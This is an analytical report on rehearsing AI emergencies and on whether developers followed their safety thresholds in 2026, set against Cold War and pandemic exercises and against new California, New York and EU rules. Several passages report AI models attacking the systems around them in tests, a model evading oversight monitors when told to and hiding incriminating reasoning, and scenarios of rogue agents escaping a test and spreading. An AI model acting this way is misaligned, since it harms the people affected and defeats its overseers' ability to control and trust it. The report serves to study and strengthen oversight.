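West Germany took much longer to fix the problems that Fallex 62 had exposed. One was that the country had no emergency legislation of its own. In another NATO exercise in 1966, 33 politicians went into the government's bunker near Bonn and rehearsed as a small emergency parliament. The real parliament created such a body when it passed the emergency laws in May 1968, almost six years after Fallex 62. The exercises probably helped, because politicians had tried out the arrangement before they voted on it.

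### Hard Rock

Britain planned a national civil defence exercise called Hard Rock for the autumn of 1982. County councils were to practise running what was left of local government from their bunkers. More than a third of the 54 councils refused to take part. Many had declared themselves nuclear-free zones and thought the exercise would make nuclear war seem survivable. Opponents also accused the planners of making the simulated attack unrealistically light. It totalled roughly 50 megatons, compared with about 200 in an exercise two years earlier.

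The government postponed Hard Rock in July 1982 and never held it. In 1983 the government introduced regulations that required councils to make civil defence plans and take part in exercises, although some councils continued to resist.

Hard Rock still showed that the plan for governing Britain after an attack depended on local authorities that would not cooperate, as crisis relocation did in the United States. An AI developer could learn something similar by inviting its cloud provider to a drill. If the provider declines, or sends somebody with no authority to switch anything off, the developer learns that its plan may depend on cooperation it would not get.

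### Proud Prophet

In June 1983, American officials played a secret war game called Proud Prophet, which lasted about two weeks and involved hundreds of people. It tested strategy more than logistics. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the country's highest-ranking officer, General John Vessey, took part themselves, and the players used real war plans.

According to the strategist Paul Bracken, who was also there, the American side tried limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviet Union to stop fighting. The Soviet side hit back harder, and the war escalated until about half a billion people were dead. Bracken writes that officials then dropped several ideas, including early use of nuclear weapons and limited nuclear war, and spoke about the subject more cautiously in public.

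This may be the best example of a game changing its players' minds, but the evidence is weak because it relies heavily on one participant's recollection and the government kept much of the official record secret. The Reagan administration also had other reasons to soften its language, such as large protests and nervous allies. Because Americans played the Soviet side, the game showed only that experienced American officials could not make limited nuclear war work against opponents who acted as Americans expected the Soviets to.

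### Able Archer 83

A rehearsal can be dangerous if somebody mistakes it for the real thing. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for requesting and ordering nuclear strikes in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Staff simulated every stage of alert up to general nuclear war and used a new format for their messages. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

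During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert. If he had recommended matching the Soviet measures, each side might have taken the other's precautions as evidence of an attack.

Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. Nate Jones, who obtained many of the American documents, thinks the danger was real, and an official American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a "hair trigger". Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders were watching closely, knew it was an exercise and did not expect an attack. The Soviet alert is well established, but there is much less evidence that anyone in Moscow was considering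 a first strike.

British officials were worried enough to suggest that NATO give the Soviet Union advance notice of exercises involving nuclear weapons. In 1986, 35 countries agreed in Stockholm to give 42 days' notice of large troop exercises. That agreement had wider origins than the British concern, and it would not have covered Able Archer, which moved few troops.

A developer's drill is unlikely to start a war, but a drill message about an escaped model could lead a customer to shut down a service or a shareholder to sell. The developer should therefore warn outside organisations that might see the messages. It also needs an agreed phrase that means "this is real". On 11 September 2001, American air defence staff were taking part in an exercise when the first report of a hijacking came in, and they had to ask whether it was real.

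### Governments rehearse an AI emergency

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, and from government bodies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. They worked through an invented cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system and discussed how to share information about it. CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), but it later published it.

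A second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, tested a draft playbook for responding to such incidents. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the players this time included operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their systems. CISA then published the playbook, and it credits the two exercises with refining it. It was sensible to try the plan before making it official. But the playbook covers security incidents in general, and neither exercise tested whether a developer would stop its own model.

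RAND's "Day After" exercises go much further into unfamiliar emergencies. Players usually act as the President's senior national security advisers. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Rich Girven, one of the researchers, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

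*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of one scenario in 2025, each with 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the exercise, a huge cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones and robots, killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and affected water and power systems. The players must advise the President before anyone knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

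Before the players learned the cause, they found their best options hard to combine. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, perhaps over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These choices support the idea of a capability-independent plan, at least for the first steps.

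They also did not know which systems the government could shut down, or how to do it without cutting off essential services. They wanted a channel to China set up before the crisis began, and in one run they realised that the agents might have compromised the communications needed to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but neither reached agreement.

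These are mostly lists of what players wanted, and the exercises did not measure whether any of it would have helped. RAND plans to address this by giving future groups some of the missing capabilities, or a prepared playbook to criticise. If groups with the playbook make better decisions than groups without it, that would be much stronger evidence in its favour. The players also thought they would need expertise from AI companies, but the four groups came from government, universities and research organisations, so the scenario could not show how quickly a developer would respond.

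RAND's biological scenario had more players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic after a virus designed with AI was accidentally released. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also had to decide whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people trying to misuse them. As with the cryptographic weaknesses, stopping a model would not have undone the harm.

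*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost most of its influence over the situation.

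Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time arguing about what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also could not assess FlowGPT independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. The report came out on 1 July 2026, less than two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's first account of that incident left out the warning signs from May and June, so the officials' reliance on the developer was a realistic difficulty.

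Other governments have also held or planned exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that the G7 countries intend to rehearse AI risks to finance but had set no date by mid-October. Britain, which is updating its War Book, plans its largest home defence exercise in several decades for 2027, according to Sky News' *UK will run the biggest home defence exercise in decades next year* (2026).

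### What the companies are rehearsing

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, Axios, 9 October 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts people off from banks, the internet, or even power and water. The attack might come from AI agents that escape an internal test or from a person who misuses a public model. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

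The planners try out worst-case scenarios, but according to Curi they focus mainly on how to quickly educate members of Congress. They assume that Democrats, whom they expected to gain power in the midterms, would move fast to shut down AI. They want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs exercises in which teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" and does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

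Preparing for Congress can be useful. After a large attack, legislators might have to decide within days whether to order data centres to shut down, and they would make better decisions if somebody had already explained what a shutdown could achieve. But the companies explaining it would also be trying to protect their own business. A rehearsal of the politics also tests different people and skills from a rehearsal of the response, so it may show that a chief executive can answer a hostile question without showing that the duty officer can stop a model at night.

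Neither company has published enough about its exercises for an outsider to judge them. OpenAI's statement could describe either frequent, difficult drills or occasional informal conversations. A company could disclose when staff last practised a shutdown, how long it took, whether the people with real authority took part, and which faults it had since corrected.

### What a rehearsal can measure

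Exercises are good at finding organisational faults. They can show that two managers each believe the other must approve a shutdown, that a contact has left the company, or that a decision with a 30-minute deadline takes two hours. These faults exist before an emergency and do not depend much on its cause.

Talking is not enough to find all of them. In January 1949, General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the American bomber force, ordered his crews to carry out a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio. Not one crew completed the mission as planned. LeMay then introduced much harder training, and inspectors later tested bomber bases without warning. Crews who had only discussed the raid around a table might well have thought they were ready. A developer similarly needs several kinds of rehearsal:

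| Rehearsal | What it can measure | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion around a table | Who thinks they may decide, and where their instructions conflict | Whether the phones and controls work |
| Call-out drill at night | How many people answer, and how quickly | Whether they would make an expensive decision |
| Stopping a real training job | How long the shutdown and restart take | How to deal with a copy of the model elsewhere |

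Small chances of failure add up when every step of a plan has to work. Suppose a response has five steps, from reaching the duty officer to getting a cloud provider to act, and each works 95% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the whole response works about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the cloud provider acts in only half of cases, that falls to about 41%. One drill has a 50% chance of exposing that weak step, and three drills have an 87.5% chance. A few drills can therefore be enough to find a serious fault.

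Exercises are much better at revealing faults in a plan than at proving that none remain. A plan that fails 26% of the time would pass ten drills in a row about once in 20 attempts, so ten successes do not rule out a failure rate that high. To rule out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence, a company would need 59 successes in a row. Even that result would apply only to emergencies like those the company had rehearsed.

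Because nuclear war never came, nobody knows how well the Cold War exercises predicted performance in one. Pandemic exercises offer a better check. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the country's plans and resources would not be sufficient, and warned that social care would struggle. When COVID-19 arrived a little over three years later, care homes struggled. By June 2020, officials had fully carried out only eight of the report's 22 recommendations.

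But the planners had assumed influenza, and COVID-19 was a different disease. They had expected the virus to spread whatever they did, so they had given little thought to mass testing or lockdowns. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The exercise exposed weak institutions but missed important responses that nobody had reason to consider in its scenario. An exercise for an AI emergency is likely to have the same strengths and weaknesses, and the weaknesses will probably be worse, because two respiratory viruses have much more in common than two arbitrary AI capabilities.

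### Emergencies the designers did not imagine

The designers of an exercise decide what the dangerous model can do, so the exercise leaves out any ability they cannot imagine, and the abilities it includes behave as they expect. In RAND's cyberattack exercises, some players concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agents. Smith and colleagues link this to how far the agents had already spread in the scenario. Since the designers chose that starting point, the players' pessimism is weak evidence of how difficult a real loss of control would be.

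Exercises can also make people too confident, as Lee Clarke feared fantasy documents would. A team that has contained the same imaginary model five times may have learned the scenario rather than how to respond. Several methods can only partly reduce these problems.

Outsiders can write the scenarios. A developer's own staff may avoid events that would embarrass their managers, or assume that a control works because they built it. Biologists, bank security staff and former emergency officials would choose different failures to test. Their scenarios should stay secret from all participants, including the chief executive.

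The organisers can also withhold the cause, so players have to rely on the general parts of their plan. RAND did this in its opening turn. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, took a similar approach in the exercise described in its *Responding to the Unknown*. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference.

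A developer could turn this into a fairly strict test. Several teams would receive the same strange signs in the first hour, such as unexpected network traffic and a test score that makes no sense. Later, one team would learn that the cause was a data error, another that it was a thief, and another that it was the model itself. Outside judges would then assess whether each team's first steps had helped, whatever the cause. If the steps helped in only one case, the plan is less general than the developer thinks. A plan that fails against these familiar causes is unlikely to do better against an unforeseen capability, though passing the test wouldn't show that a plan would work against one.

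Unannounced drills are the best way to find out whether people are available. In 1977, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, ordered an unannounced rehearsal of the President's evacuation from the White House. According to later accounts, the helicopter arrived far behind schedule, and guards who did not know about the drill nearly fired on it. With a week's notice, the helicopter would probably have been on time and nobody would have discovered either fault.

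But such drills need careful preparation. In January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency started an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. The recorded message included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". An employee took it for a real attack and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way, partly because nobody had drafted one. A developer should start with drills that cannot affect customers, and should draft a false-alarm correction before it practises sending alerts.

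Developers and governments also have to fix the faults that exercises reveal. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends regular drills and suggests that the government update its plans to address the limitations they reveal. A developer could make one person responsible for fixing each fault, set a deadline and then repeat the step that failed. Repeating that step is more informative than running a new scenario, because it shows whether the developer can learn from its exercises.

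Finally, a developer can let an AI model play the opponent in an isolated copy of its systems. The designers would give the model a goal but not script its moves, so it could surprise them. This would probably be the most realistic exercise available, but it would need strong containment, because the July 2026 emergency began as an internal test. It would also test the plan only against a current model's abilities, although the plan is supposed to work against later models.

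## Have developers followed their plans when a threshold was reached?

An exercise takes managers a few hours, so it cannot show whether they would keep a promise that delayed a valuable product. Real decisions are better evidence, and there were three in 2026. In April, Anthropic kept its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. In August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The Astra decision is the best test because OpenAI had a written rule that required it to stop.

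### The rule that applied to Astra

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in force in August. If a model reached the Critical level in hacking, OpenAI had to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard when Astra's test results came in. The framework listed the security practices required for a High model but not for a Critical one, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any of its models reached that level. Staff therefore had an instruction to stop but no published standard for starting again. They may also have had little practice, since the 2025 version gave safety drills lower priority than continuous attempts to break the company's safeguards.

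AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version an improvement but objected that its sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. The review concluded that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

### From the finding to the release

OpenAI took four weeks to go from the first finding to a public release:

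- **6 August:** After several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded at night that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra.
- **7 August:** OpenAI announced the finding. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent.
- **18 August:** OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra.
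- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted the large run.
- **1 September:** OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released Astra.

The two pauses had different causes. OpenAI imposed the two-week pause to make its research systems more secure after the Hugging Face incident, and it covered some of Astra's training. The 7 August pause was the response to the threshold, and it covered only Astra work that fell short of the new controls. OpenAI had begun to slow down before the finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that earlier that week a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Some of the delay in August would therefore have happened without the threshold.

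OpenAI's first response to Astra's results came within a day, whereas the company had taken 54 days to begin stopping the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in. Astra's results concerned a named danger, and the framework specified who should receive them and what level of ability mattered. This is good evidence that a written threshold helps a company start responding.

The evidence that Astra was safe to release is more mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gave each model an opportunity to attack the systems around it instead of doing its task. Without the safeguards used in public products, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of trials and Astra in none.

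OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI relies on those monitors as a second line of defence, so this weakens one of the safeguards it had just judged sufficient. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution that not observing failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

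### Whether a partial pause was enough

Read strictly, the rule required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra. Forlini understood it this way and reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing a model's development at the threshold. On this reading, OpenAI broke its rule. On 18 August, it was carrying out some of Astra's training and testing because that work met its new requirements. The company was also still working on those requirements, which it said it had "defined and started implementing" over the preceding weeks.

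OpenAI could argue in its defence that the halt was to last only until it had specified a standard, not until every job met it. If OpenAI settled on the stricter controls on 6 or 7 August, the halt ended almost as soon as it began, and work that met the controls could continue. OpenAI could also argue that it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, only that it could not rule this out. In that case, it did more than the rule required, because the controls were in place by the time it made the formal finding on 1 September.

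The second defence is weak because a company that has to halt only after a formal finding can postpone the finding until it is ready. The framework also called for "extreme caution" with models that were merely forecast to reach the Critical level. The first defence fits the wording better, but it would let OpenAI end a halt by writing a document. OpenAI has not published a document that sets out a Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether the standard existed on 7 August or what it contained.

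OpenAI probably served the purpose of the rule, which was to keep the company from developing a dangerous model without stronger protections. But it did not "halt further development" as most readers would understand the phrase. A better rule would list the activities that must stop, such as training, testing and internal use, and require the company to publish the standard before resuming any of them.

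In its August statement, OpenAI also said that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. It deserves some credit for this, since the framework had not required the two-week pause. But OpenAI was also admitting that its plan was inadequate the first time a model reached the framework's highest level. Axios notes that most of the document dated from 2023, when the Critical thresholds were still hypothetical.

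It is also unclear who made the decisions. The framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. The Safety Advisory Group cannot block it, though the board can reverse it. OpenAI did not name the person who decided, or report what the group recommended, in any of its three statements. OpenAI had also reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, though the report is disputed. If true, it would raise doubts about who did the underlying work, but it would not settle whether the company followed its rule, because the framework gives the decision to the leadership.

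OpenAI delayed Astra without a matching pause from its main competitor, Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevent behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic had by then disclosed that its models had also breached real systems during testing, so its position is hard to accept without more evidence. OpenAI described the cost of its security work as "great" but gave no total. It had not published a release date for Astra beforehand, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the delay was.

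### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had no comparable rule when it restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (7 April 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It hoped the partners would find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

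Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". None of the policy's thresholds concerned hacking, and Anthropic judged the risks that the policy did cover to be low. It thought the risk from new biological or chemical weapons would have stayed low even if everyone had been able to use the model.

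Commentators disagree about what the footnote implies. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* treats it as a sign that the policy had failed to control the release. One commenter replied that Anthropic may have meant only that the model's danger was specific to hacking, not the general kind the policy addresses. Both readings can be right. The policy played no part in the most important safety decision Anthropic had made about a release, which is a fault in the policy even if the decision was good.

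Leaders therefore improvised the main decision, though they had some established procedures. Anthropic already tested its models for hacking ability, and outside groups, including government bodies, tested this one. Early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use.

This is the closest any company came in 2026 to holding back a model because of an ability outside its own thresholds. OpenAI had foreseen hacking and set a threshold for it, but Anthropic had no agreed point at which to act. People who want developers to stay free to use their judgment can fairly cite the case. But nobody could have relied on Anthropic to restrict the model, because the company had published no conditions for imposing or lifting the restriction. Different managers could have released the model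 and still followed the policy.

The restriction on the public lasted until June, when Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI later limited who could use Astra's strongest hacking abilities while preparing a broader release. The two companies ended up with much the same arrangement, although only one had a threshold for hacking.

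Anthropic was less careful about reporting. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public learned of the company's risk assessment. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* argues that Anthropic was late in publishing the risk analysis its policy requires on release, because some partners appear to have had access well before 7 April. That depends on whether giving a model to partners counts as a public deployment, and the deadline is not much use if the company can choose which event triggers it. Anthropic might reply that about 40 further organisations received access only on 7 April, but the post calls that distinction unprincipled.

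Anthropic also acknowledged that late in its testing it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that its conclusions increasingly relied on subjective judgments.

### The threshold for accelerated research

Those judgments mattered most for the threshold on automated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the test in Anthropic's July policy. The threshold is reached only if the company observes or expects that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from extra computing power or other resources.

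Outsiders had doubted Anthropic's assessments for months. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility of a large speed-up well before AI could do all the research.

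Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its progress, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public claim was accurate as a central estimate, but it hid how close the company was to its threshold.

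METR published two documents on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts this estimate with Amodei's public appeals for the industry to slow down.

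The estimate is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3, so two years of progress might take from 8 to about 18 months. METR's comparison period also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, so a doubling on one measure may not be a doubling on the other. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, still concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

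In a 10 November amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic made its own finding that it had met the threshold. It had written in an earlier amendment that it "may imminently meet" it. Anthropic based the finding on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. Zinner notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

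Anthropic was less cautious here than with Claude Opus 4, when it acted because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold. OpenAI did the same with Astra. If Anthropic had applied that standard to its research, it would have had to treat the threshold as met by August, when it privately thought this plausible. It waited until November, almost four months after the date of the models that METR reviewed.

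Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy requires a delay mainly when the company has a clear lead or has weaker protections than all its closest competitors. To judge either condition, Anthropic must estimate what its competitors have in their laboratories, and outsiders know even less about that. The policy can also require outside review of a Risk Report once a model passes the threshold. But Anthropic based its finding on models it expected to build, so on a literal reading the delay and review requirements may not apply until such a model exists.

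The threshold was meant as an early warning, so it is reasonable that reaching it did not trigger a shutdown. But a warning should at least start a specific task with a deadline, and the public could see no such task after Anthropic's finding. The company paused the general release of new advanced models 20 days later, as Eadicicco reported. The timing suggests a connection, but the policy did not require the pause.

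### Comparing the decisions

| | Astra | Mythos Preview | Accelerated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | None that applied | A threshold, with a compulsory delay only in limited circumstances |
| Who decided | OpenAI; the framework gives the decision to its leaders | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| How fast | Partial pause within a day, release after 28 days | Public decision six weeks after internal use began | Finding almost four months after the models METR reviewed |
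| Cost | Delayed training and a later release; no total published | Sales to the general public for about two months; no figure published | None that the finding itself imposed |
| Who could check | Outside groups could test the model, but not whether OpenAI had met its rule | Outside groups tested the model, but the policy set no standard for the decision | METR saw private evidence, but could publish only part of it |

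In every case, the company that made the decision also stood to lose from it. METR came closest to checking a decision independently. It read the private report and other internal data, and could publish its main conclusions even where they differed from Anthropic's. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions prevent the public from checking the reasoning. Readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR does not profit from the models.

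OpenAI had the strictest rule and responded fastest, as supporters of if-then commitments would predict, but the rule may not have caused the response. In the Mythos Preview decision, Anthropic restricted a similar ability without any rule. OpenAI had also just had a serious and embarrassing incident, and might have slowed down in August whatever its framework required.

The evidence is also biased towards companies that report on themselves, because a developer that reached a threshold and kept quiet would leave no case to study. Anthropic's August report shows how easily the public can miss a case, since readers learned of the private estimate only because METR had access to it. The evidence doesn't show how Google, Meta or xAI would behave.

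OpenAI kept its promise on one reading but not on another, and Anthropic's policy required little in either of its two cases. Even three clear successes would have been weak evidence that developers follow their plans, because a developer that kept its promises only 37% of the time would still keep three in a row about one time in 20.

None of the decisions forced a company to give up a model it had built. OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards within a month and Anthropic within a few months, so both could be cautious and still sell their products. A company whose protections would take two years to build would face a much harder choice, and no developer is known to have faced it. Both companies had also been testing for hacking ability and had written thresholds for automated research before they had to decide what to do, so none of these capabilities was strictly unforeseen.

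## Who can hold a developer to its plan, and who must act with it?

Unlike a wartime government, a frontier developer cannot make others carry out its plan. Laws passed since 2025 have begun to pressure developers to keep their promises, but they do much less to make cloud providers, competitors or foreign companies act when a danger spreads beyond the developer's computers.

### California and New York

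The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents", so these companies must now have some kind of response plan.

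The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

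A company can still rewrite its framework without approval or advance notice, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expects to break a promise can therefore withdraw it first and explain later. The law also allows developers to make promises in other documents. OpenAI's rule about halting development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. It is uncertain whether the Attorney General could have enforced that rule when OpenAI continued some work on Astra in August.

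The law is weakest on unforeseen capabilities. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying property worth over $1 billion. The harm must also come from a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The last category is broad because it applies whatever ability the model uses to evade control. But a model that gave its users a previously unimagined way to cause mass harm might fall outside the definition.

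Employees may turn out to be more important than fines, because the people on duty can tell whether a company followed its plan on a particular night, while outsiders rarely can. A developer must not punish staff who manage these risks for telling the authorities that it has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public. It must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and its directors must normally see the reports at least once a quarter.

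New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar but requires faster reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the 30-day rule for a rewritten framework are the same as California's.

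The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Lawmakers originally set these at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must also give a new state office three contacts, in order of priority. This small provision could be more useful than the fines in an emergency.

The federal government could challenge both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them.

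### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice gives much more detailed instructions. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

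The Code's chapter on safety, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines according to the harm. After a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has:

- two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
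- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The company must then update its report at least every four weeks and submit a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report must include what the company has done and what it recommends that the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later, so a developer does not have to understand a capability before reporting what it did.

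A signatory may rewrite its framework, but less freely than in the United States. It must record how and why the framework changed, and send the full version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of approving it. The framework must also remain "state-of-the-art", and the company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Publishing a reason would therefore not be enough to let a signatory delete its protections, though the signatory still makes the first judgement about which risks are acceptable.

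The Code also deals more directly with capabilities that nobody has listed. Signatories must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and must reassess their frameworks if a model develops materially different abilities or a near miss suggests that the model's risks are unacceptable. These rules set no trigger for an unforeseen capability, but a company that looked only for the dangers on its list would break its commitment.

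Under the European Union's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a company that breaches the Act or obstructs the Commission up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking the voluntary Code is not in itself grounds for a fine. The Commission can also demand documents, examine a model and order corrections. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), it can also require a company to take a model off the market.

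| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
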